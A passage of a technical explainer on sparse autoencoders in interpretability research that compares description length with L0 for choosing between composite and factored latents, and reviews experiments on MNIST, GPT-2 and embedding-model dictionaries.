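$$65 \times \log_2\frac{25{,}001}{25{,}000} \approx 0.00375 \text{ bits per token}$$

That increase is tiny, but it applies to every token, including those where A and B don't occur together. To offset it, the composite must be active on at least $0.00375 / 21.6$ of tokens, or about 1 in 5,800. More data doesn't change this threshold, because both the increase and the saving grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

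For a dataset of $N$ tokens, the two requirements add up:

$$p_{AB} > \frac{284}{N} + \frac{1}{5{,}800}$$

| Tokens in the dataset | How often the pair must occur |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 330 |
| 1 million | 1 in 2,200 |
| 10 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 5,800 |

The direction adds more to the description length than the longer indices do until about 1.6 million tokens, after which the indices add more.

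The bit count's threshold, which L0 lacks, excludes most pairs of independent features. Two such features would each have to appear on about 1.3% of tokens to coincide on 1 in 5,800, but the average latent in this dictionary is active on only 0.26%. Even at 0.5%, nearly twice that average, two independent latents coincide on 1 token in 40,000.

Correlated features can pass much more easily. In general, the threshold for a large dataset is

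$$p_{AB} > \frac{L_0}{D} \times \frac{1}{(B + \log_2 D)\ln 2}$$

The first factor is the frequency of an average latent, and the second is about one fifteenth in the GPT-2 example. If A is an average latent, a composite of A and B is therefore worth adding when B is present on at least about a fifteenth of A's occurrences. Many related features probably meet that condition, so counting bits this way would still allow many composites.

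The threshold also falls as the dictionary grows. With a million latents and the same L0, it would be about 1 in 290,000, because adding one more latent to a dictionary that wide barely lengthens the index. Index length is therefore a weaker safeguard against composites in the widest dictionaries, which also have the most room for them.

These thresholds depend somewhat on the code. The bound pays for the order of the 65 active latents, which the receiver doesn't need. Sending only the set, as Ramírez and Sapiro do, takes

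$$\log_2\binom{25{,}000}{65} \approx 648 \text{ bits}$$

instead of 950. Removing one active latent then saves 15.6 bits instead of 21.6, so a direction needs about 390 joint occurrences to repay its cost, and the frequency threshold becomes about 1 in 4,100. A larger change would be to give common latents shorter indices than rare ones. A rare new latent then adds almost nothing to the cost of the others, and whether it saves bits depends mainly on how correlated the two features are.

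All of this applies when the dictionary's width can grow. Ayonrinde and colleagues note that a composite has to meet a stricter condition when the width is fixed, because its latent could instead represent a feature that has none.

### Strokes in handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues also tested their approach on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders with different widths and values of L0 on the images themselves instead of on a network's activations, usually for more than 1,000 passes through the data. They then compared the autoencoders that reached a squared error of 0.015 on test images.

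For each of these autoencoders, they rounded the magnitudes as coarsely as they could without noticeably raising the error. About 5 bits per active latent was enough, and it changed the squared error by about 0.0001. They then measured how often each latent took each rounded value, calculated the entropy of that distribution, and summed the entropies over all latents. The entropy is the average number of bits an efficient code would need, so a rarely active latent adds little to the total. They judged the autoencoder with the lowest total to be the best.

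The results fell into three regimes. Narrow dictionaries with many active latents had long descriptions because the sender had to transmit many magnitudes, and the length grew in proportion to L0. Their latents looked like small fragments that could belong to many digits or, at the densest settings, like the diffuse patterns that principal component analysis produces. Very wide dictionaries with few active latents also had long descriptions, because specifying which latents were active took many bits. Their latents resembled whole digits from the dataset.

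The dictionary with the shortest description was between the fragments and the whole digits. Its latents looked like pen strokes, longer than the fragments but still general enough to appear in several digits. A loop or a vertical line is a plausible part of a digit in the way that a colour is a part of a coloured shape, so minimising description length here gave a fairly factored dictionary rather than one of whole-digit composites. Minimising L0 at the same error would have given the whole digits.

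Ayonrinde and colleagues compare this minimum with the bounce in Anthropic's synthetic data. The MNIST result is weaker in one respect, because nobody knows the dataset's true number of features. The judgement that strokes are the right parts comes from looking at the latents, and the experiment covers only one simple dataset at one level of error.

The measured total also leaves out the dictionary. MNIST has only 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. At 8 bits per entry, spread over the training images, one latent's direction adds about 0.1 bits per image and a thousand add about 105. By the earlier bound, a code with 20 of 1,000 latents active and 5 bits per magnitude takes about 300 bits per image. The directions would therefore add substantially to the total for a dataset of this size, and including them would favour narrower dictionaries.

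Holding the error on test images fixed helped keep the autoencoders from memorising whole images. A dictionary with one latent for every training image would need only about 21 bits to describe each of those images, but it would reconstruct new ones poorly. The team still had to stop training some of the wide autoencoders early to prevent overfitting.

The result may also depend on the chosen level of error. A commenter on the forum version asked whether one autoencoder could be better when few bits are available and another when there are more. One author expected this if all latents used the same precision, though the team had not tested it rigorously. If so, no single dictionary gives the shortest description at every level of accuracy, and someone who wants a finer reconstruction might end up with different latents.

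### Selecting a dictionary by bits and training one on them

The MNIST method uses description length only to choose among autoencoders that have already been trained. Each one learned its latents by minimising reconstruction error under a limit on active latents, so the usual incentives for composites still applied during training. If none of the trained dictionaries separates two features, the method can't find one that does. It also takes a lot of compute, because every combination of settings needs a separate training run. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest adding the entropy to the training loss as a next step.

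Several later papers still count bits only after training. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, compare 288 trained dictionaries for DINOv3, a vision model, and include the cost of the directions. Their total for each token is

$$\log_2\binom{D}{L_0} + L(\text{magnitudes}) + L(\text{residual}) + \frac{L(\text{dictionary})}{N}$$

The residual is the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Counting the bits needed to encode it lets us compare dictionaries at the same accuracy, even when their autoencoders have different errors. Fel and colleagues chose that accuracy by degrading the activations until performance on other tasks suffered. Image classification and segmentation were almost unaffected when the activations kept 80% of their variance, but depth estimation needed about 90%.

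For an ordinary autoencoder, their dictionary term is roughly $\tfrac12 D(d-1)\log_2 N / N$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. It would be about 29 bits per token over ten million tokens for their widest dictionary, which has 32,768 latents in 768 dimensions. Identifying 64 active latents takes about 664 bits, so this accounts for most of the description length even when the dictionary is included. Their main finding is that dictionaries built from small groups of directions give shorter descriptions than ordinary ones. They caution that the minima are shallow and that only the direction of the effect is reliable.

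*Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) measures the size of messages between AI agents without counting the dictionary, which makes sense if both agents already have it. For each active latent, it counts the same bits as the GPT-2 bound: 12 bits to name one of 4,096 latents, plus the bits for its value.

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, make that assumption explicit. They also describe an autoencoder as a way to send activations, but the sender and receiver agree on its weights beforehand, and the cost of a message is simply L0. Under these rules, composites are often the best choice. In one of their examples, a dictionary has two latents for three orthogonal features, and both latents may be active. It can represent B and C separately and leave out A, or it can have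 one latent for "A and B" and one for B alone. The second option has the lower error when

$$p_{AB\text{ only}} > p_{C\text{ only}} + p_{AC\text{ only}} + p_{BC\text{ only}}$$

where each term is the share of inputs that contain exactly those features. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that the way to reduce such mixing without losing sparsity or accuracy is to change the training data. That conclusion depends on treating the dictionary as free and on counting every active latent equally, however many latents there are to choose from.

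*Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) trains a compressor for GPT-2's activations to minimise a combination of message length in bits and prediction error. It encodes the activations with learned probability models rather than a sparse dictionary. At one layer, the compressor reduced the activations from 12,288 bits per token to 150 without raising GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of prediction error.

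This is about a ninth of the 1,405 bits in the autoencoder example, though the two figures come from different layers and use different measures of accuracy. The gap suggests that a sparse dictionary is far from the shortest way to send what GPT-2 needs for its predictions. Training on description length would therefore need a constraint like independent additivity, because minimising bits alone could favour a code with no latents, factored or composite, that can be understood separately.

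## How correlated two features must be before a combined latent saves bits

The bound $L_0(B + \log_2 D)$ gives every latent an index of the same length. If common latents instead get shorter descriptions than rare ones, whether a composite saves bits depends mainly on how much more often its two features occur together than they would by chance.

### Two on-off features

Ayonrinde and colleagues compare the factored dictionary with the three-latent split for features that are either absent or present at a fixed strength. The sender then has no magnitudes to send and only reports, for every latent on every input, whether it is on or off. If a latent is on for a share $p$ of inputs, an efficient code for these reports takes an average of

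$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per input. That is 0.08 bits for a latent that is on 1% of the time, 0.47 bits at 10%, and 1 bit at 50%.

They code each latent separately and add up the bits, which gives

$$\text{factored: } H(p_A) + H(p_B)$$

$$\text{composite: } H(p_A - p_{AB}) + H(p_B - p_{AB}) + H(p_{AB})$$

Suppose A and B are each present on 10% of inputs. If they are independent, they occur together on 1%, and the factored code takes 0.938 bits per input while the composite code takes 0.954. The three-latent split always lowers L0, but here it lengthens the message. If the features occur together on 5% of inputs, the factored code still takes 0.938 bits and the composite code takes only 0.859. The two codes break even when the features occur together on just under 2.5% of inputs, which is a correlation of about 0.16. (Correlation here is 0 for independent features and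 1 for features that always occur together.)

Ayonrinde and colleagues conclude that minimising description length keeps weakly correlated features separate and merges strongly correlated ones. They see this as a way to limit undesirable feature splitting, such as when dozens of latents represent the letter "P" in different contexts.

### Why a threshold exists

The two dictionaries carry the same information. If we know whether A and B are present, we know which of the three exclusive latents is on, if any, and vice versa. A joint code, which gives one description to each of the four possible states, would therefore take the same number of bits for both dictionaries. Any difference in bits comes from coding the latents separately.

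Separate coding wastes bits whenever the latents depend on each other, because the report on one latent partly repeats what another report has already conveyed. The waste is the sum of the separate entropies minus the length of the joint code. For two features that are each present on 10% of inputs, it works out as follows:

| Both present | Correlation | Joint code | Factored, separately | Composite, separately | Waste, factored | Waste, composite |
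|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.11 | 0.922 | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 2.5% | 0.16 | 0.923 | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 5% | 0.44 | 0.848 | 0.938 | 0.859 | 0.090 | 0.012 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.469 | 0.938 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |

Factored latents waste no bits when the features are independent, but their waste grows quickly as the correlation rises. The composite dictionary's three latents almost always depend on each other, because at most one can be on. If "A only" is on, the other two must be off, so coding them wastes bits. This waste stays between 0.012 and 0.016 bits over most of the range, so a composite saves bits once the dependence between the features exceeds roughly that amount.

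At 5%, the composite dictionary saves 87% of what a joint code would save. A composite latent thus exploits a correlation while each latent is still sent separately.

### About 2.7 times the chance rate

For rare features, the break-even point follows a simple rule. Whenever both features are present, the factored code names A and B, which takes about $\log_2(1/p_A) + \log_2(1/p_B)$ bits. The composite code names only the pair, which takes $\log_2(1/p_{AB})$ bits. It also has to report on all the other inputs that the new latent is off, and this adds about $\log_2 e \approx 1.44$ bits for each time the latent is on. (A's own latent needs fewer bits for "off" reports after the split, but its remaining activations are rarer and so take longer to name. These two effects cancel.) The codes are equally long when

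$$p_{AB} = e\,p_A\,p_B$$

A composite of two rare features therefore saves bits if they occur together more than about 2.7 times as often as chance would predict. The exact figures for two equally common features are close to this unless the features are very common:

| Frequency of each feature | Together by chance | Together at break-even | Ratio | Correlation at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
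| 30% | 9% | 17.3% | 1.9 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 1% | 2.5% | 2.5 | 0.16 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.027% | 2.7 | 0.017 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.00027% | 2.7 | 0.0017 |

The required correlation falls roughly in proportion to the features' frequency. In the GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 latents, an average latent is active on 0.26% of tokens. Two such latents need a correlation of only about 0.0045, so B has to be present on 0.7% of A's occurrences, compared with about 7% when all indices have equal length.

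This weakens the case that description length limits feature splitting. Even loosely related words and topics probably occur together at several times the chance rate. If the letter "P" is three times as common in some context as elsewhere, a latent for "P in that context" saves bits, not counting the bits needed to store its direction. The measure mainly penalizes composites of unrelated features, and only slightly. For two independent features, each active 1% of the time, the three-latent split lengthens the message by less than 0.1%.

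The threshold can be much lower if A and B have magnitudes in a fixed ratio whenever they occur together. The composite then needs one magnitude instead of two, which saves another $B$ bits each time and lowers the break-even rate by a factor of $2^B$. At 7 bits per magnitude, a composite would save bits even if the pair occurred at only a fiftieth of the chance rate. The fixed ratio is a strong dependence between the two latents, although a correlation calculated only from whether each latent is on or off would not reflect it.

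### Minimum-entropy codes

The idea that a good code leaves little dependence between its parts comes from research on vision. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field trained a dictionary on small patches of natural photographs. They reasoned that if a code preserves the information in an image, its joint entropy cannot fall, so reducing the individual coefficients' entropies must reduce the dependence between them. They called this a minimum-entropy code, a term they took from the neuroscientist Horace Barlow.

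Olshausen and Field used sparsity as a stand-in for low entropy. They conjectured that any image consists of a few elements from a large set, and they penalised activity to keep most coefficients near zero. Training reduced the entropy of a coefficient from 4.6 bits to 4.0. The stand-in fails for two independent features, because the three-latent split makes the code sparser but increases the sum of the entropies.

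Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison explain in *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes* (1989) why a code with independent parts would be useful to an animal. To judge whether an event predicts a reward, the animal needs to know how often the event happens anyway. If the parts of the code are independent, it can work out the frequency of any combination by multiplying the frequencies of the parts. For two independent features that each occur 10% of the time, with one latent each, this correctly gives 1% for the pair. If the latents instead represent "A only" and "B only", each is on 9% of the time, and multiplying gives 0.81% even though they are never on together.

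A minimum-entropy code need not be factored, however. Barlow and colleagues proved that enlarging a code's output can sometimes lower its entropy. When the correlation is above the threshold, for example, the three-latent split takes fewer bits than two latents. They also approximated a minimum-entropy code for keyboard characters by repeatedly recoding pairs and triples of the original seven bits, much as a growing dictionary might add latents for combinations of features.

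Barlow's *Unsupervised Learning* (1989) gives independence a similar role. When elements are independent, an animal can learn associations with individual elements and with logical combinations of them, such as "A but not B".

Barlow (2001), in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, argues that his original hypothesis put too much weight on compression. In a compressed code, many units tend to be active at once, and each also responds to many other inputs. The brain then has no unit that can count how often a particular input occurs, and estimates from overlapping units are unreliable. In one simple model, counting $R$ different inputs accurately took about $R$ units, whereas $\log_2 R$ units are enough to tell the inputs apart.

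When the frequency of a combination matters, one argument for composites is that a latent for "A and B" counts joint occurrences directly, which neither factored latent can do alone. Barlow distinguishes manifest redundancy, which comes from unequal frequencies of single elements, from hidden redundancy, which comes from unequal frequencies of combinations, and recommends codes that turn the hidden kind into the manifest kind. A composite latent does this for two correlated features by representing their joint frequency as the frequency of a single latent, whereas a factored dictionary leaves the correlation hidden in the relation between two latents.

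### Why anyone would code the latents separately

If the sender knew how often every combination of latents occurs, it could code the latents jointly, and both dictionaries would need the same number of bits per input. Code length would then give no reason to prefer either dictionary. The comparison therefore depends on why the latents are coded separately.

Ayonrinde and colleagues base it on independent additivity. If $z$ is a set of active latents and $e(z)$ is an explanation of it, they require

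$$e\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big) \approx \sum_i e(z_i)$$

Under independent additivity, the explanations of individual latents add up, as when we understand "big blue ball" from its words. A dictionary of 25,000 latents has about 312 million pairs, and nobody could learn how the latents in every pair interact. Independent additivity also lets a researcher change one latent and predict the effect without checking all the others.

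They then infer that the description length of a set of latents is the sum of the individual lengths. This inference is less secure than the requirement. A linear decoder adds the same directions however the sender compressed the message, so a person could decompress a jointly coded message and still interpret each latent separately. The sum is easier to defend as the description length for a reader who knows how common each latent is but not which latents tend to occur together.

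Zemel and Hinton point out that if training minimises message length, separate coding also pushes a network's hidden units towards independence, because any information that two units share makes the message longer than necessary. Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, shows that using an ordinary sparsity penalty, summed over coefficients, is also equivalent to assuming that the coefficients are independent, each with its own probability distribution. Natural images may have no linear code with independent coefficients, so Olshausen suggests replacing this assumption with one that includes dependencies between pairs of coefficients.

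The "A only" latent fits poorly with independent additivity. Its direction is $v_A$, so its effect on the reconstruction is easy to explain without mentioning B, but explaining when it is active requires mentioning B, because it is off whenever B is present. Ayonrinde and colleagues want people to be able to interpret latents both by what activates them and by what they affect. This problem has little effect on the bit count, where it accounts for only part of the 0.012 to 0.016 bits that the composite dictionary wastes in the example with two features at 10%.

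### When one feature implies the other

Every bird is an animal, so the latent for "bird" can never be on where "animal" is absent. Suppose 10% of inputs contain an animal and half of those contain a bird. The sender could (1) report on "animal" and "bird" separately, (2) replace "animal" with a latent for animals other than birds, or (3) report on "bird" only when "animal" is on. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare the last two.

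| Code | Bits per input | In the example | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Animal" and "bird", separately | $H(p_A) + H(p_B)$ | 0.755 | 0.15 |
| "Other animal" and "bird", separately | $H(p_A - p_B) + H(p_B)$ | 0.573 | 0.10 |
| "Animal", then "bird" if "animal" is on | $H(p_A) + p_A H(p_B/p_A)$ | 0.569 | 0.15 |

The conditional code never takes more bits than the separate exclusive latents, because it is as short as the joint code. When there is no animal, there can be no bird, so "bird" takes no further bits. When there is an animal, the code for "bird" uses the frequency of birds among animals. The conditional code therefore conveys the joint state of both features without redundancy.

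The exclusive latents have a lower L0 because the conditional code activates two latents for every bird. The conditional code's L0 is $p_A + p_B$. Ayonrinde and colleagues give it as $p_A + p_{B|A}$, which would be 0.6 in this example. The second term should be multiplied by $p_A$, because $p_{B|A}$ is the share of birds only among inputs with an animal.

Replacing "animal" with "other animal" is feature absorption. When animals appear in at most half of inputs, absorption takes fewer bits than two plain latents coded separately, so switching from L0 to a description length that codes latents separately would not discourage it. A conditional code does discourage it, but only slightly, because it is 0.004 bits shorter than the absorbed one.

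Magnitudes could easily reverse that result. If "bird" needs its own 7-bit magnitude whenever it is on, the conditional code grows by 0.35 bits per input. It would remain shorter only if the receiver could predict the magnitude of "bird" almost perfectly from that of "animal". If the two magnitudes vary independently, the absorbed latents can no longer reconstruct every bird exactly with one active latent, so the extra bits make the conditional code's reconstruction more accurate.

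Conditional coding also works for features that are merely correlated. The sender encodes A, then encodes B with one code if A is on and another if A is off. For two features that are each on for 10% of inputs and occur together on 5%, a factored dictionary can then reach the joint code's 0.848 bits, below the composite dictionary's 0.859. But the receiver must know how often B is on with and without A, and allowing this for every pair would give up independent additivity.

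Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a compromise in which latents form small trees and a child can be active only if its parent is. A person then has to understand each tree as a unit, but not the interactions between trees. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) build an autoencoder with this constraint in *Tree SAE*. The encoder sets a child's magnitude to zero whenever its parent is inactive, and training periodically moves inactive children to parents where they could be useful.

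Cao and colleagues found that co-activation is not enough to identify a meaningful parent. One latent responded to times such as "today" and "morning", but was also weakly active on every token that activated a latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". Another latent was active on 20% of tokens and had no clear meaning, yet it covered nearly all activations of many specific latents. They therefore also require the directions of both parent and child to help reconstruct the child's concept. They train each level of the tree to improve on the reconstruction from the levels above it.

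Choosing parents by bit count alone would let in some of these false parents. Making a rare latent the child of one that is active on 20% of tokens saves about 2.3 bits each time the child is active, whether or not the two are related in meaning. A parent active on only 1% of tokens saves about 6.6 bits, so description length at least favours narrow parents over broad ones.

### One index for a group of directions

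If several directions are usually needed together, a code can group them and send one index. Zemel and Hinton's bumps of activity are an early version of this. In one experiment, a bump's two coordinates and a correction for any misfit could replace 100 activities.

The block-sparse dictionaries of Fel and colleagues apply the principle to trained autoencoders. Each block is a small group of directions, and the encoder selects whole blocks. With $G$ blocks of $b$ directions and $k$ blocks active, naming the active blocks takes

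$$\log_2\binom{G}{k} \quad\text{bits, compared with}\quad \log_2\binom{Gb}{kb}$$

for the same number of directions chosen one at a time. For eight active groups out of 1,000, with four directions in each, the index takes about 64 bits. Naming 32 of 4,000 single latents takes about 265. Both codes then send 32 magnitudes.

Coding the latents singly takes 201 more bits because it allows any 32 to be chosen, including combinations that never occur. A block code allows only whole blocks, and it takes more bits than single latents when the groups don't match the data, because it has to send four magnitudes for each active block even if only one direction is needed. At 7 bits per magnitude, the block code takes about 288 bits. Single latents take the same number when about 18 of them are active, so the blocks save bits only if, on average, more than 2.25 of the four directions in each active block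 are in use.

Unlike a composite latent, a block that contains the directions for A and B can reconstruct both features at any ratio of magnitudes, and it still needs only one index.

Fel and colleagues compared description lengths on DINOv3 and found that the best block size depended on the design. In one design, the directions within a block are orthogonal and the encoder reuses the decoder's directions. When the code had to preserve 80% of the variance, this design took fewer bits than an ordinary autoencoder at every dictionary width and sparsity they tried, and the best blocks had two to four directions. In a less constrained design, the best size was one, two or three directions depending on the setting, so single latents sometimes took the fewest bits.

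Each comparison changes the block size but keeps the total number of blocks and the number active fixed, so the indices take the same number of bits throughout and the results don't isolate the saving on indices. Larger blocks did better because they left a smaller residual to encode, which outweighed the bits for their additional magnitudes and directions. A direct test of the saving in the example above would compare dictionaries with equal numbers of directions, such as one with 8 of 1,000 four-direction blocks active and one with 32 of 4,000 single latents active.

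The blocks seem to match something in the model. When Fel and colleagues allowed up to 16 directions per block, the average block spread its activity over only about three. In the image model InceptionV1, one block represented curves of every orientation, while each latent of an ordinary autoencoder covered only a narrow range of angles.

Blocks don't settle the choice between factored and composite latents, though. The encoder selects a block by its overall strength, which stays the same if we rotate the directions inside it. If a block covers the plane spanned by "red" and "triangle", its two directions could be "red" and "triangle", the composite and its perpendicular, or any other pair at right angles. All give the same reconstruction and the same index. Fel and colleagues therefore look at how the block's output varies across inputs instead of interpreting each learned direction, so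 the smallest unit with its own meaning is the whole block.

### Two equally sparse codes for one activation

Even with a fixed dictionary, L0 sometimes cannot choose between two explanations of the same activation. Suppose a dictionary has orthogonal directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ and a third direction, $f_3 = (f_2 - 3f_1)/\sqrt{10}$. Then

$$f_1 + f_2 \;=\; 4f_1 + \sqrt{10}\,f_3$$

Each code uses two latents and reconstructs the activation exactly. If a person has labelled the three latents, their interpretation of what the network is representing can be quite different depending on which code they read.

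Description length can break the tie, because an unusual magnitude takes more bits to send than a common one. Suppose all three latents are on equally often and their magnitudes follow the same exponential distribution with an average of 1, so that small values are the most common. The code on the right then takes about 7.4 more bits than the code on the left. L1 is also lower for the left code, at 2 compared with 7.2 for the right. The two measures agree because the number of bits grows in proportion to the magnitude under an exponential distribution, so minimising bits here is the same as minimising L1.

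Other magnitude distributions can change which code is shorter. If $f_1$ has a magnitude near 4 on half of its activations and near 1 on only one in 64, sending the 4 takes one bit and sending the 1 takes six. The code on the right is then shorter unless the magnitude of $f_3$ takes many more bits to send than that of $f_2$. The distributions also depend on the encoder that produced them. If an encoder has always chosen the code on the right, large magnitudes of $f_1$ will be common, and that code will therefore take fewer bits.

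At equal magnitudes, "red circle" plus "green square" gives the same vector as "red square" plus "green circle", so neither L0 nor L1 can distinguish the two pairs. If the first two latents are each on for 4% of inputs and the other two for 1% each, the first pair takes about 4 fewer bits to describe. Choosing the shorter description therefore favors the more common objects, which is a sensible guess but would be wrong for a picture that shows a red square and a green circle.

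The L0 tie that matters most for factored dictionaries occurs when A and B have independent magnitudes. Using A and B gives the same L0 as using the composite and whichever feature is stronger, but L1 favours the composite. To compare the two codes in bits, suppose both features are always present, with magnitudes spread evenly between 0 and 1 and rounded finely. The magnitudes take almost the same number of bits in both codes. But the composite code also has to convey which feature is stronger, which takes two bits if it records separately whether the A latent and the B latent are active. The composite code is therefore about 1.9 bits longer per input, so description length favours the factored code, unlike L1.

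## What trained dictionaries show as they grow

A wider dictionary has room for more composites and for more of the features that previously had no latent. In the earlier calculation, composites took up a growing share of the latents under a fixed L1 penalty. Martin-Linares and Ling describe a similar expectation in the field that broad concepts keep fragmenting as dictionaries grow, and that many new latents are only narrower versions of old ones.

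Two teams have trained series of increasingly wide dictionaries on the same activations. One found that larger dictionaries combine latents from smaller ones, and the other found that mixtures in small dictionaries split into separate latents in large ones. The two series differed in how many latents were active at once, which may explain much of the disagreement.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

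Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304 and the same sparsity penalty. They compared pairs of autoencoders by adding latents from the larger one to the smaller one, which they call stitching. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary probably represented that information already, and the stitched dictionary now adds it twice.

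Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted the larger dictionary's latents by direction. A latent counts as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary is below 0.7, and otherwise as a reconstruction latent. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) In the dictionary of width 1,536, they found 657 latents that were novel relative to the dictionary of width 768. One responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of about 0.3. On tokens that activate this latent, the smaller autoencoder's squared error is 0.59 higher than on other tokens, while the larger autoencoder's is 0.29 higher.

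The remaining latents overlapped with those in the smaller dictionary. The team linked each new latent to every old one it resembled and swapped each linked group together. On average, these swaps lowered both the error and L0, so the larger dictionary represented similar information with fewer active latents. Some new latents resembled several old ones, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble those for "blue" and "square".

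The cutoff of 0.7 may hide other composites. An equal mixture of two perpendicular directions has a similarity of 0.71 with each, so it only just counts as a reconstruction latent. An equal mixture of three has a similarity of 0.58 with each and would count as novel, even if the smaller dictionary had a latent for each of them.

### A second autoencoder for the directions

Leask and colleagues also looked for composites by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 latent directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. It was trained to reconstruct each direction using about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents" at a time.

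The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for rugby included sports, Ireland and words starting with R. In a test of such decompositions, GPT-4o-mini read descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and tried to pick that latent's own description from five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. But the wrong options described random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough.

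A comparison with ordinary dictionaries gives better evidence. The meta-latents had directions close to those of latents in autoencoders of similar width. When the team replaced each meta-latent's direction with that of its nearest ordinary latent and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. So latents in the large dictionary are, at least in part, combinations of directions that smaller dictionaries also learn.

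The meta-latents explain only 55% of the variance in the directions. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, a forum post on the method ("SAE" is short for sparse autoencoder), says that meta-latents may not be more basic than the latents they describe, and it doesn't claim that they are the true parts of the network's computation. A shared component also doesn't prove that sparsity put it there. Latents for "labrador" and "poodle" would share a "dog" direction after feature splitting, but they would also overlap if the network itself used similar directions for related things.

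L0 rose by less than 4%, from 42.4 at width 3,072 to 43.9 at width 98,304. If every latent stood for one feature, the wider dictionary should have more latents active on a typical token, because it would represent the same common features and many rarer ones. L0 should rise by about 40% if the frequency of the feature with rank $r$ is proportional to $1/r$, and roughly triple if it is proportional to $1/r^{0.7}$. Composites could explain why L0 rose so little. Narrow dictionaries may also use several latents to approximate a feature they lack, which would raise their L0.

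### The most common features first

Peng and colleagues predict that composites dissolve. Their theorem about exact dictionaries does not cover a dictionary that is too small for all $M$ features, but a second result, which they call the recovery principle, does. Suppose that a dictionary has $m < M$ latents and may activate $K$ of them, the number of features present on each input. Rank the features from most to least common, and let $p_i$ be the share of inputs with feature $i$. The total frequency of the features beyond the first $m$ is

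$$T(m) = \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

Any dictionary whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible then recovers every feature for which

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. To recover a feature means to have a latent that points in nearly the same direction and, above some threshold, activates on nearly the same inputs. Widening the dictionary shrinks $T(m)$, so the guarantee covers more and more features, starting with the most common.

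The proof requires exactly $K$ features to be present on every input and, whenever one is present, any other to be absent with at least some fixed probability. The magnitudes must vary over every combination of values between 0 and 1, so no two features can stay in a fixed ratio. The dictionaries must also be well-behaved, which again excludes the three-latent split from the start.

The guarantee is also weak. If feature frequencies fall as $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, the number of features it covers grows with dictionary width $m$ as $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. For $\alpha = 2$, a dictionary 100 times as wide is guaranteed to recover only ten times as many features. The guarantee does not apply when $\alpha$ is below 1, as it was for the Gemma Scope latents that Michaud and colleagues measured.

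In simulations, Peng and colleagues found that trained autoencoders recover many more features than the theorem guarantees. They generated 512-dimensional data from 4,096 features, with eight present at a time, and trained TopK autoencoders with eight active latents. At an exponent of 1.6, at least 93% of the latents at each width had a counterpart with a similar activation pattern at every larger width. Allowing far fewer than eight active latents lowered this share considerably.

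A feature that implies another violates the theorem's conditions, since "animal" is always present when "bird" is. A separate theorem covers families with one parent and two children, where exactly one child is present whenever the parent is. If a family is common enough, the dictionary has one latent that activates with the parent and a separate one for each child. The threshold is the same as before, except that each family takes up three latents.

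This theorem fixes when the latents activate but not exactly where they point. For a parent P and a child Q with directions $a_P$ and $a_Q$ and magnitudes $z_P$ and $z_Q$,

$$z_P\,a_P + z_Q\,a_Q = (z_P + t\,z_Q)\,a_P + z_Q\,(a_Q - t\,a_P)$$

for any $t \ge 0$. The child's latent can point slightly away from the parent's direction as long as the parent's latent makes up the difference, and both still activate on the same inputs. A negative $t$ would move the dictionary towards absorption. It would also give the parent's latent a negative strength whenever the parent is weak and the child is strong, which the encoder does not allow.

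### Which latents persist

Peng and colleagues tested their predictions on Google's Gemini Embedding 2 (3,072 dimensions) and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B (4,096 dimensions). Both are embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. The researchers trained TopK autoencoders on about 90 million texts, doubling the width from 512 to 131,072. They used 32 active latents for widths up to 4,096, 128 for the two largest widths, and 64 for those in between.

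They call a latent persistent if it has a one-to-one match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in every larger dictionary. At width 4,096, 72.6% of the Gemini latents and 69.4% of the Nemotron latents were persistent. The team also retrained some of the smaller dictionaries with 128 active latents:

| Width | Gemini, 32 or 64 active | Gemini, 128 active | Nemotron, 32 or 64 active | Nemotron, 128 active |
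|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 58.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 39.3% | 38.9% | 41.5% |

Common latents were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts. The larger dictionaries had about as many broad latents as the smaller ones, plus a longer tail of specific ones. For comparison, the team sorted the same vectors into clusters, which is much like using a dictionary with one active latent per input. As the number of clusters grew, the clusters got smaller. If growing dictionaries only split their latents, those latents should have become narrower in the same way.

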